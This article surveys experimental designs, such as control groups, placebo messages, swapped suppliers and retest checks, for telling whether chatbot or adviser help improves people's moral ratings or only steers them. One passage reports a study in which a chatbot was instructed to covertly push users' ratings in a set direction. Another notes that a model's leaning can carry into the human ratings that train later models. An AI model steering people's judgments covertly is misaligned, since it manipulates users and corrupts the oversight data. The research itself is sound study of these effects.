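# Experimental designs that separate reflective improvement from supplier steering in moral judgments

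## What does an aided moral rating measure?

A moral rating is a number a person gives to show how right or wrong they think an act or policy is. Some studies ask for the rating straight away. Others first give the rater help, such as a page of facts, a set of arguments, a talk with a chatbot or time to think, and the rating that follows is an informed moral rating. It often differs from the one the same person gave before the help. The rater may have thought better about the case, the source of the help may have passed on a bias, or the rating may have changed for unrelated reasons. Experimenters have several designs for telling these possibilities apart, some of them familiar from drug trials: control groups that get no information or a placebo, swapped sources, balanced arguments, blind repeat ratings, later follow-ups, and checks on whether different sources lead people to the same answer.

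### Why anyone collects these ratings

AI developers need human judgments to train and check their models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement". Some of that judgment concerns values. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers to prompts on which reasonable people differ. OpenAI then revised parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used data from the same project and observed that people in such settings are "rarely just judging whether an answer is correct". They also weigh neutrality against guidance, or caution against helpfulness. OpenAI listed among the project's limits that participants had judged each behaviour in isolation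 and that better methods would need more context and more time for deliberation, which is roughly the argument for informed ratings.

Human moral ratings also serve as a standard for evaluating models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests of a model's moral competence mainly check whether it matches human judgments. The stakes could be high. In its report on a *Nature* paper with Google DeepMind researchers, the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision that no one should hand to a model before establishing whether it is morally competent.

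The help may come from a model. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) treats AI assistance for human evaluators as one way to keep oversight workable when people can no longer check outputs unaided, since unreliable oversight tends to reward behaviour that only looks desirable. If model A helps people make moral ratings, and those ratings then train or grade the next model, any leaning in A's help can reappear in that model.

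Opinion researchers were interested in informed ratings long before chatbots. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and answers again. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose such polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people. They concede that the experts who pick the briefing facts cannot do so from a "view from nowhere".

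Another reason psychologists and philosophers study moral advice is that people already take it from machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot use, describes clusters of conversations in which users seem to repeatedly ask for moral verdicts and accept them without reasoning of their own.

### Why there is no answer key

For comparison, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People judged the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences, each of which already had a trusted label, so the researchers could tell good help from bad. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but not when they saw only search results and evidence.

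An answer key can also reveal harm that an average hides. Shi and colleagues included a dataset in their test suite only if at least 90% of its labels were accurate and experts or curated keys supported them. In one form of help, a model offered three candidate answers with short rationales. Groups of three raters got 61.7% of the questions right with this help and 62.5% without it. But the aided raters shared more of the model's mistakes. On the questions the model had got wrong, which could be identified only with the answer key, accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without.

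Moral datasets have many labels, but the researchers who use them do not treat them as an answer key. The Commonsense Norm Bank holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes as a record of participants' views, not a standard for anyone else's. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) measures movement toward and away from the labels of ETHICS, a widely used benchmark of moral scenarios, and calls them an operational reference rather than objective moral truth. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three annotators labelled each item, drawn from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background. The majority label can hide the minority's reasons, and two judges can choose the same label on different moral grounds. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps the full spread of verdicts, instead of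 a single label, for 22,451 personal dilemmas from an online forum. Agreement on these dilemmas ranges from unanimity to an even split.

Scoring a changed rating against a majority label shows whether the rater moved toward the majority, but not whether the majority was right. Even if every moral question has a correct answer, researchers still need a way to find it without relying on the kind of ratings being tested. A few cases are so clear that everyone would accept an answer key, but few people want help with those cases.

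### Supplier, shift, steering, improvement, deference

In an invented case, a hospital has one bed left and two patients who need it. It gives the bed to the patient most likely to survive rather than the one who arrived first. Raters score the decision from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly permissible), and their mean score is 40. After discussing the case with a chatbot, model A, they score the decision again, and the mean is 55.

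The supplier is the model, person or prepared text that provides the information, in this case Model A. The shift is the difference between the ratings before and after the information is provided, which here averages 15 points.

Steering is a shift that would have gone elsewhere if the supplier had favoured something else. Suppose that model A leans toward saving the most lives, while model B leans toward first come, first served. If the same raters would have ended lower after talking to B, their move to 55 was at least partly steering. A supplier can steer without lying and without meaning to steer anyone. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) produced steering on purpose by randomly assigning people to a rule-minded or a consequence-minded version of one model, and each group moved toward the principles of its own version.

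Reflective improvement is a shift that makes the judgment better founded by a standard stated in advance, such as true factual beliefs or consistency across cases. A rater who corrects a false belief that the two patients had equal chances has improved by the factual standard. The standard needs to be stated in advance because otherwise any researcher who likes the new answer can find some way in which it is better.

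Deference means adopting a view because the supplier recommends it, not because of the reasons given. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, contrast it with weighing the reasons for oneself, and add that one change of mind can involve both. The distinction matters in practice because, in one of their experiments, a recommendation with only filler text persuaded people about as well as one with good reasons.

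These categories overlap because they concern different things. Steering concerns how another supplier would have affected the rating, improvement concerns how well founded the rating now is, and deference concerns what moved the rater. Suppose two models each give a rater true but selective information. Model A gives the chances of survival, 70% for the favoured patient and 20% for the other. Model B omits these figures and instead gives the fact that doctors' survival estimates are often wrong in an emergency. Either statement leaves the rater better informed, but the direction in which the rating moves still depends on which model supplied the information, so the same shift can reflect both learning and steering.

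The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) was instructed to act as a neutral ethics coach, push the user's rating in a set direction without announcing that direction, and above all make the rating "more justified and more reflective". If it succeeded on every count, its users would have been both steered and improved, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two happened.

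Deference can also accompany improvement, since a rater who copies a very consistent adviser will become more consistent. Whether that counts as progress depends on the standard. Many of the philosophers whom Landes and colleagues cite would say it does not, arguing that copying verdicts does nothing for a person's own moral understanding.

### The same rater under different suppliers

The definition of steering contains a "would have", and some notation makes it precise. For one rater and one case, let

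- Y0 be the rating that the person would give at the second asking after no information,
- YA the rating that the person would give after hearing from supplier A,
- YB the rating that the person would give after hearing from supplier B.

All three are answers the same person could give at the same moment. Y0 may differ from the first rating, because people change their scores even when nobody tells them anything.

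Imagine a rater whose first rating is 42, and for whom Y0 = 45, YB = 50 and YA = 60. If this person talks to A, the shift is 18 points, and it splits into three parts:

(Y0 − first rating) + (YB − Y0) + (YA − YB) = 3 + 5 + 10 = 18.

Three points of the change would have occurred with no information at all. Another five would have occurred with either supplier. These five are the common shift, the part of the change relative to no information that is the same across suppliers. The last ten points are the supplier effect, the part that changes when the supplier is swapped. If B had lowered the rating to 30, below Y0, the two suppliers would have had no shift in common.

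Nobody can observe all three numbers for the same rater. A rater who talks to A reveals only YA, and sending that person to B afterwards does not recover YB, because they have already heard A. Random assignment gets around this problem. If raters are assigned at random to A, B or no supplier, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and with enough people the mean rating in group B is a fair estimate of the mean rating group A would have given after talking to B instead. If raters chose their own supplier, those who already cared most about saving lives might choose A, and their high scores would be weak evidence of A's influence. Shi and colleagues describe the differences between their aided and unaided raters as observational comparisons, not as effects of the help.

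Randomisation reveals only average effects. If A raises half of the raters' ratings by 20 points relative to B and lowers the other half's by 20, the mean supplier effect is zero even though every rating depended on the supplier. Randomisation also tests only the contrast that the researcher set up. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that counterarguments from a chatbot changed people's moral judgments, but it advises caution in attributing the change to the chatbot itself because no group received counterarguments from a human.

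A supplier effect near zero also does not rule out shared bias, a leaning common to all the tested suppliers, because swapping one supplier for another cannot reveal it. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how six leading chatbots moved people's policy views. That result is equally consistent with six even-handed chatbots and with six that have the same slant.

### Six explanations for fifteen points

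In the hospital example, the mean rating rose from 40 to 55 after a conversation with model A. At least six things could have produced this change, so the increase alone doesn't show that the raters' judgment improved.

- The ratings may be unstable. People rarely give exactly the same number twice, and if the study had selected raters for their low first scores, chance alone would carry the average upward. Repeat ratings with nothing in between measure how much the scores wander.
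- Being asked twice may have an effect of its own, because a second request invites a second thought. A no-information group that also rates twice captures this movement along with the instability, and the researcher can subtract both.
- The recommendation may have done the work. Model A said that the hospital acted permissibly, and the raters deferred. Placebo information, a message matched in form to the real one but lacking the ingredient under test, isolates this when one group gets the recommendation with reasons and another gets it with filler.
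- The reasons may have done the work. This is the explanation closest to reflective improvement, though poor arguments persuade people too. Giving the reasons without any verdict shows how far they carry the rating alone.
- The choice of reasons may matter more than their quality, if model A told the truth and left out whatever spoke for the patient who came first. Swapping in a supplier with another leaning, or giving every rater the best case on each side, shows how much of the shift hangs on the selection.
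- The raters may have wished to please. A change in answers that comes from guessing what the experimenter wants is a demand effect. Blind re-rating, in which people score the case again without knowing their earlier score, the supplier's identity or the purpose of the comparison, removes many of the cues for such guesses.

The six explanations can operate at once, and their effects need not be additive. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, people moved toward a recommendation accompanied by filler and away from one accompanied by absurd reasons, so the effect of a recommendation depends on what accompanies it. Two more designs help test several of the explanations at once. In a delayed follow-up, raters give their rating again after days or weeks, when the urge to please the experimenter may have faded. However, a rating that model A steered can last as long as one that the rater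 thought through. A convergence check tests whether raters who heard from different suppliers reach the same answer. If they do, the idiosyncrasies of any one supplier are a less likely explanation, but this evidence is weaker the more the suppliers resemble one another.

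## How much do moral ratings move without any new information?

Some of the 15-point rise in the hospital example might have happened even if the raters had never talked to model A. To measure this kind of change, researchers have people rate a case, wait, and have them rate it again without new information. Psychologists call the agreement between the two sets of scores test-retest reliability and usually report it as a correlation, r. An r of 1 means that the first scores predict the second perfectly, and an r of 0 means that they don't help at all. Designs that use placebos, swapped suppliers or delayed follow-ups all compare one set of ratings with another, so researchers need to know how much ratings change on their own to judge whether a difference is large.

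### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they rated the same cases again, with the characters' names changed to make the cases harder to recognise.

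The correlation between the two sessions averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and those that did moved by about two points. Overall, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Only 5% of participants gave the same rating both times on all six dilemmas, so a few erratic people do not account for the changes. However, 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint.

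If unchanged ratings count as zero, the average movement was about 0.95 points on a scale six points long. That is equivalent to about 16 points on the 0–100 scale of the hospital example, so a single rater's move from 40 to 55 is unremarkable. The same move in a group mean would be much more surprising, because individual ups and downs largely cancel. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and r is 0.66, individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 × √(2 × 0.34), or about 21 points, but the mean change among 100 raters has a standard error of only about 2. Chance could easily move that mean by two or three points, but practically never by 15.

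The correlation alone can mislead. In a dilemma about a transplant, only 30% of ratings changed, by far the lowest share of the six dilemmas, yet r was 0.61, below the average for the six. This is probably because most people gave similar answers to begin with, so a few large reversals were enough to lower the correlation. Reporting both r and the share of changed ratings gives a better picture than reporting only one.

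Before this study, Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had tested 122 adults in two sessions and concluded that moral judgments are robustly consistent. Participants answered yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas, then answered them again at least eight days later. The correlation between sessions was also 0.66, but Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and then averaged those. Averages are more stable than single answers because random variations in the answers tend to offset each other. The earlier result is therefore compatible with quite unstable judgments of single cases, which informed-rating studies usually examine.

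Longer questionnaires benefit from the same averaging. *Moralized Rationality* measured how far people treat reliance on logic and evidence as a moral matter. Its questionnaire scores had a retest correlation of 0.77, which was no lower after four months than after two. If views had been drifting steadily, the longer gap should have weakened the correlation. Much of the movement in such scores may therefore be fluctuation from one occasion to the next, already present after a short wait.

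### Had people changed their minds for a reason?

Participants might have changed their ratings because they thought about the dilemmas during the week or argued about them with friends, rather than by chance. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session. The analysis included 241 people.

The researchers reasoned that a change of mind based on reasons should last. But ratings that had changed between the first two sessions had about three times the odds of changing before the third, compared with ratings that had stayed the same. People who scored high on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were not clearly more likely to change their ratings. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. Those who reported this and whose ratings had in fact changed accounted for about a sixth of all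 the changes.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that these checks are imperfect. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and one of the thinking-style scales was unreliable in this sample. The persistence check also counted any second change, whether the rater went back to the first answer or moved further from it. Still, if reasons had driven most of the changes, at least one of the checks should have shown some sign of that.

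### Hard cases and easy ones

Newer studies have had participants choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a decision closer to real policy. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave participants some of these choices repeatedly, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their larger study, which analyzed 52 people, participants stuck to their usual choice about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, and 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided.

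Carelessness doesn't explain the difference well. After each choice, participants had to confirm it or go back, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. In the divisive cases, they also took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they stuck to it. A participant's choices were least stable when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found the same pattern with 404 people, who changed their answer to a repeated kidney case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some participants also relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers need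 to collect people's reasons as well.

These findings show that no single estimate of instability fits all cases. A researcher who measures instability on easy cases and subtracts it from a shift in ratings on hard ones will subtract too little.

There is less evidence on everyday moral conflicts, such as whether to stop and help a stranger or catch the bus. *Decision-making in everyday moral conflict situations* offers two matched sets of 20 such cases for repeated testing. A researcher can use one set before giving participants information and the other afterward, so that they can't repeat answers they remember. The two sets produced almost the same share of altruistic choices, 59% and 60%, and had a split-half reliability of 0.77. That reliability figure measures agreement between the sets at one sitting, not how answers change over a week.

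### Extreme ratings drift back

Unstable ratings are the biggest problem when a study selects people by their first rating. A very low score often reflects both a low opinion and a temporary influence, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading. That influence will probably be gone a week later, so the second score tends to be closer to the average even though the opinion probably hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

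A short derivation gives its size. Let m be the group mean and x a rater's first score, and assume that the mean and spread of the ratings are the same on both occasions. Treat each score as a lasting part plus a momentary part that averages zero. The correlation r is then the share of the variation between raters that comes from the lasting part. Of this rater's distance from the mean, x − m, we should expect a share r to remain at the second rating:

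expected second rating = m + r × (x − m).

Subtracting the first score gives

expected change = (1 − r) × (m − x).

With a group mean of 40 and an r of 0.66, a rater who starts at 10 should rise by 0.34 × 30, or about 10 points, without any new information, and one who starts at 90 should fall by 17.

Suppose a researcher tests whether model A can win over people who condemn the hospital's decision by recruiting only raters with low scores, averaging 15. Their mean should rise by 8.5 points even if the chatbot has no effect. Among raters who strongly approve, averaging 80, the mean should fall by 13.6 points. A chatbot that argues against each rater's view will therefore seem to persuade both groups. If the researcher keeps everyone, the formula gives zero because the group starts at its own mean. Regression therefore cannot explain the rise from 40 to 55 if the study didn't select its raters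 by their first scores.

Selecting cases by their ratings causes the same problem. Imagine 200 cases with an average rating of 50, each rated by only a few people. For a study of persuasion, a researcher picks the ten lowest-rated cases, which average 20. If the correlation between the cases' mean ratings on two occasions is 0.8, those ten should rise by 0.2 × 30, or 6 points, on the next round without any persuasion. To deal with this, the researcher can collect two ratings before giving any information, select cases using one and measure the shift from the other, or can use a control group selected in the same way.

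The supplier can also introduce selection effects. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), a collection of human moral ratings for testing models that handle images and text, annotators had to reconfirm any rating that differed from a model's by at least one point. They changed 366 of the 5,284 flagged ratings, or 6.9%. This is far below the 49% for the sacrificial dilemmas, perhaps because the annotators still remembered their answers. But a rating that is unusually high by accident is more likely to be flagged, and will tend to fall when the annotator reconsiders it. If the model's ratings are fairly typical, annotators will therefore appear to defer to it even if they ignore it.

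### What to compare the informed raters with

In the hospital example, the no-information group rates the case on the same two dates as the raters who talk to model A, and its mean rises from 40 to 42. Because raters are randomly assigned, both groups are equally prone to regression to the mean and are exposed to the same news. The supplier is therefore not needed to explain 2 of the 15 points, which leaves 13 to explain. With 100 raters, the 2-point shift may itself be due to chance. Estimating it to within about one point either way would require about 1,700 raters, given the spread assumed earlier.

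The two-point rise could come from the passage of time or from having rated the case before. Researchers can test this by having another group rate the case only once, on the later date. If that group's mean is also 42, the better explanation is something that happened in the meantime, such as a news story about hospital beds. If its mean is 40, giving a first rating probably caused the rise.

Some raters should also receive the information without having given a first rating. People who have given a rating of 40 may feel bound by it or start to wonder what the experimenter wants. If raters without a first score end at 60 after talking to model A, while those with one end at 55, then giving a first rating made people move less. The full version has four groups, with and without a first rating and with and without the information, and psychologists call it a Solomon design.

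A think-alone group shows what raters would have worked out for themselves, which none of these groups does. Its members spend as long on the case as the others spend with model A, but without a supplier. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments in which some people were asked to think about their reasons before judging moral dilemmas. Their judgments were more sensitive to moral norms than those of people who answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions. The people who thought about their intuitions are a useful comparison because they too had something to think about. But the researchers did not control which reasons came to mind, as PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reported. Asking raters to think also doesn't guarantee that they will, so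 it helps to have them write their reasons down.

If the think-alone group had also reached 55, model A would have added nothing to the average beyond what raters could do for themselves. Subtracting the think-alone group's movement as noise would still be a mistake, because that movement is a good candidate for reflective improvement, and a conversation may be useful precisely because it gets people to think. Comparing model A's raters with the no-information group measures the whole effect of talking to model A, while comparing them with the think-alone group measures what model A contributed beyond an occasion to think. Some experiments vary both the time to think and the arguments raters see, because time may matter more when there is a good argument to think about.

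### Stable ratings can be wrong

If model A's users give steadier ratings afterwards, that does not show that their moral judgment has improved, because a chatbot that hardened a prejudice would also make ratings more stable. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found, in five studies covering 19 topics, that people's attitudes were more stable over time the more they saw them as based on morality. Two people with conflicting moral views can both give perfectly stable ratings, even though at least one of them is wrong.

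Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasonably object that if someone calls an act wrong on Monday and right on Friday, having learned nothing new, both judgments cannot be correct, and without an independent check it is unclear which one to trust. This is most worrying when the case is clear. On a close call, a rater who gives 48 one week and 53 the next may be reporting honest uncertainty, and the kidney studies suggest that this explains a good deal of the instability. The average of several such ratings probably represents the person's view better than any one of them. If a conversation led the rater to settle firmly on 55, the ratings would become more consistent, but the rater's judgment would improve only if the reasons for 55 were good.

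## Do the reasons move the rating, or would any message do?

In the hospital example, the raters who talked to model A ended 13 points higher than those who only rated the case twice. The conversation gave them a few minutes with a chatbot, a second look at the case, the verdict that the hospital had acted permissibly, and reasons for that verdict. Any of these might have caused the difference, so researchers need several kinds of placebo information to separate them.

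| Placebo | What raters still get | What it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chat on an unrelated topic | Time with a chatbot | Everything about the case |
| A neutral restatement of the case | A second look at the case | The verdict and the reasons |
| A bare recommendation, padded to equal length | A verdict in a message of the usual length | The reasons |
| A recommendation with absurd reasons | A verdict, and something where the reasons should be | Any merit in the reasons |
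| True but irrelevant facts | Information, and a supplier who seems well informed | The bearing of the facts on the case |

The unrelated chat is the easiest control to make. Hewitt and colleagues, for example, had a control group talk to a chatbot about travel. But such a chat differs from the real conversation in too many ways to show which part of the conversation mattered. A padded recommendation is much closer to the real message. It is padded because a long answer may look more careful than a short one, whatever it contains.

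Absurd reasons are a flawed placebo because they give raters evidence that the supplier is unreliable. Irrelevant facts avoid this problem. In the hospital example, a chatbot could recommend the hospital's decision and add the year the hospital opened and the number of its wards. If those facts moved ratings as much as the survival figures did, raters would be responding to how informed the chatbot seemed.

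### A laptop, an uncle and some fortune-telling squirrels

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments using everyday dilemmas with people in the UK. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

The researchers reasoned that if people defer, they should listen more to an adviser they trust. In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Those who read selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot but did not follow his advice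 more closely.

In the second experiment, 490 people rated a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave some of them useful answers and others useless ones, such as advising a person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Everyone then read sensible advice on the original dilemma, either selfish or altruistic, which the researchers had prepared. The useless chatbot got an average quality rating of −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, against 38 for the useful one. Even so, the dilemma ratings of people who read selfish advice and those who read altruistic advice moved about 29 points apart after the useless chatbot and 24 after the useful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

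Trust in the adviser therefore seemed to matter little. Participants could have been weighing the reasons, or they could have been accepting any advice that looked sensible. The third experiment, with 663 people, tested this by giving everyone a recommendation to choose the selfish option and varying what came with it:

- Good reasons: the extra $100 could pay for education or a new device, and the uncle would probably understand.
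- No reasons: the message recommended selling the laptop for more money and then retold the dilemma to fill the space.
- Absurd reasons: laptops can become sentient and might resent a low price, and fortune-telling squirrels favour the sale.

The mean fell from 25.3 to 16.9 across the groups given good reasons and no reasons combined, so people became more selfish. The drop was 6.9 points without reasons, and the published figures imply about 9.9 points with good ones. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference. After absurd reasons, the mean rose by 6.9 points, away from the recommendation. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. They suggest that people follow moral advice when it "seems good enough" and check it only for obvious faults.

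Participants who received good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, even though their ratings had not clearly moved further. Asking raters what changed their minds is therefore a poor substitute for a placebo group.

One weakness of the experiment as a test of reasons is that every group got advice, so we don't know how much the ratings would have changed without any. If asking people a second time had by itself lowered the mean by 2 points, the bare recommendation would account for about 5 points and the absurd reasons would have pushed people back by about 9.

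The messages also differed in more than their reasons. In the laptop dilemma, the message without reasons opened with "I recommend", whereas the one with good reasons argued for the sale without stating the verdict as bluntly. The clearer verdict may have made up for the missing reasons. The retold dilemma also mentioned the new opportunity to get $300, which is the main reason to sell. It is hard to describe a dilemma without giving the reasons on each side, because those reasons make it a dilemma.

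### The same result on a footbridge

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025; published in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*) reported a similar result for a much graver choice. In a preregistered experiment, they asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people.

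Before answering, participants read a question to an adviser and the adviser's reply, which either favoured or opposed sacrificing one person to save five. The replies came from ChatGPT in December 2022. In half of the conditions, the researchers kept the verdict and deleted the arguments for it. They also varied whether participants thought the reply came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser. The table gives the percentage who then judged it right to push the stranger.

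| Adviser and advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, in favour | 70 | 77 |
| ChatGPT, against | 27 | 23 |
| Moral adviser, in favour | 75 | 78 |
| Moral adviser, against | 18 | 19 |

Ratings shifted strongly with the direction of the advice, and adding arguments made almost no difference. Averaged over the two advisers, people who got opposite recommendations differed by 50 points when the advice included arguments and by about 57 when it didn't. Krügel and colleagues did not pad the shorter replies without arguments, but this hardly matters, since any effect of extra length should have helped the replies with arguments.

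Participants did notice the arguments, rating the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6 when it came with an argument and 3.29 when it did not. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are uncomfortable and any advice offers a way out, which people justify after taking it. That may be right, but the experiment did not measure discomfort or relief. It also had no group without advice, so the 50-point gap between people given different recommendations doesn't show how far either recommendation moved them.

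### When removing the facts made a difference

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found the opposite in *Just the Facts*. In two experiments, 2,193 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. A model turned each description into a statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They then discussed it with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and rated it again.

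In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Costello and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Belief still fell by 9.1 points when they warned participants that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and by 11.9 when they presented the exchange as a debate. It fell by 11.6 points when they told the chatbot to inform rather than persuade, and by 13.8 when they roughly halved the length of its answers. But when they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

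That chatbot still told participants that the theory was false, so its messages resembled a bare recommendation. It used stories, analogies and appeals to think of the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The second experiment included a control conversation about an unrelated topic: cats and dogs, firefighters or medical care. The researchers had kept only people whose first rating was at least 50, so ratings could have fallen through regression to the mean alone. Belief fell by 1.4 points after the unrelated chat and by 14.6 after the standard conversation, so regression was a small part of the effect.

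Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to avoid facts removed several things at once, including cited sources and precise claims. The instruction also added appeals to emotion. If these annoyed some believers, the comparison overstates how much the facts contributed. A cleaner placebo would have stated that the theory was false and filled the rest of the message with neutral material, as Landes and colleagues did.

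### Why did reasons matter for conspiracies but not for dilemmas?

The most likely explanation is that a moral dilemma usually states the relevant reasons, while a factual dispute does not. Someone who believes that NASA faked the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave may not know that a horizontal rod held it out, and a chatbot can tell them. Readers of the laptop dilemma already know about the promise and the extra $100, and readers of the footbridge dilemma already know that five people will die, so four more sentences mostly elaborate on those facts.

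If this is correct, reasons should matter more in moral cases where the supplier knows something the rater does not. For example, researchers could leave the patients' chances of survival out of the hospital case and have the chatbot supply them. The chatbot would then be changing the rater's beliefs about the facts as well as arguing about values. None of these three teams tested a moral case like that, so it is too early to conclude that reasons do little in moral judgment generally.

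The quality of the reasons may also have differed. The chatbot in Costello and colleagues' experiments responded to the evidence each participant gave. Landes and colleagues used the same four sentences for everyone, and in their third experiment those sentences defended breaking a promise for money. Participants in their first experiment had rated the quality of selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for altruistic advice. The "good" reasons were better than the ones about squirrels, but many readers probably still found them weak. A better test would give raters the same verdict with strong reasons, passable reasons or none.

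The difference in format, a dialogue in one study and a single message in the others, matters less. When Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with one tailored message, the message produced an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, measured against the unrelated chat. The evidence on political issues is mixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Dialogue may strengthen an effect, but a single message with good content can produce most of it.

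*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) varied the delivery while keeping the arguments much the same. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued for a position on immigration or school policy, usually against the participant's own view. Some participants read a general message, and others read one tailored to their background and views. Others had a six-turn conversation with the model, either a debate or a motivational interview, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

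The researchers had a model summarise each text in one sentence to check that the arguments were alike, and the summaries overlapped heavily across the four formats. Two control groups read a message or had a chat about board games. Compared with these controls, the formats generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The general message did about as well as the tailored one and the debate, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points.

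The motivational interview was often the weakest format, and on immigration it had no clear effect. It was also the only format in which Argyle and colleagues told the model not to introduce new arguments. This fits the view that content matters more than delivery, but it does not isolate the effect of reasons, because an interviewer who asks questions differs from an advocate in many other ways. The other formats combined a clear position with arguments for it, so they cannot show which of the two persuaded participants.

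### Equal effects do not prove deference

Even if good reasons and filler move ratings equally, raters may still have been responding to reasons, because they can supply their own. Someone who reads a recommendation to take the $300 may start thinking about what the money could buy and whether the uncle would mind. The recommendation would then have directed attention to one side of the case, and the rater would have done the reasoning. Deference and this kind of prompted thinking predict the same average rating.

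To test whether raters supply their own reasons for a bare recommendation or defer to it, researchers can use cases for which good reasons are hard to think of. In these cases, the recommendation should lose most of its effect if raters had been supplying reasons, but keep it if they had been deferring. Researchers can also ask raters to write down their thoughts before the second rating, though the writing might itself make them reflect more.

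The effect of the absurd reasons does not settle the question either. Raters may have lost confidence in AdviceAI, as Landes and colleagues suggest, but they may also have assumed that an adviser offers the best argument it has. If the best argument for selling the laptop online is an absurd one about squirrels, that is some evidence that the uncle should have it. A rater who thinks this way is reasoning about the dilemma, not just deciding whether to obey.

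Costello and colleagues have evidence against the kind of deference that depends on seeing AI as an authority. They pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but even people with fairly low trust changed theirs by about 11 points relative to a control group. People could still be deferring to any message that sounds competent.

A small study will often miss a real difference between two effects, so a non-significant difference does not show that they are equal. To support a claim of equality, researchers use an equivalence test. They state in advance the smallest difference that would matter, say 3 points, and claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and 3.

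Landes and colleagues do not report such a test, but their published figures allow a rough one. For the groups with good reasons and no reasons together, 443 people, the mean drop was 8.4 points with an F statistic of 65.67. The square root of F is about 8.1, so

standard error of the mean drop ≈ 8.4 / 8.1 ≈ 1.04,

standard deviation of individual changes ≈ 1.04 × √443 ≈ 22.

With about 221 people in each group,

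standard error of the difference between groups ≈ 22 × √(2 / 221) ≈ 2.1.

Good reasons moved ratings about 2.9 points further than filler did (90% interval roughly −0.5 to 6.3). The reasons might have added nothing or nearly doubled the 6.9-point effect of the bare recommendation. If the true difference were zero, showing that good reasons and filler were equivalent to within 3 points would take about 900 people per group, four times as many as the experiment had.

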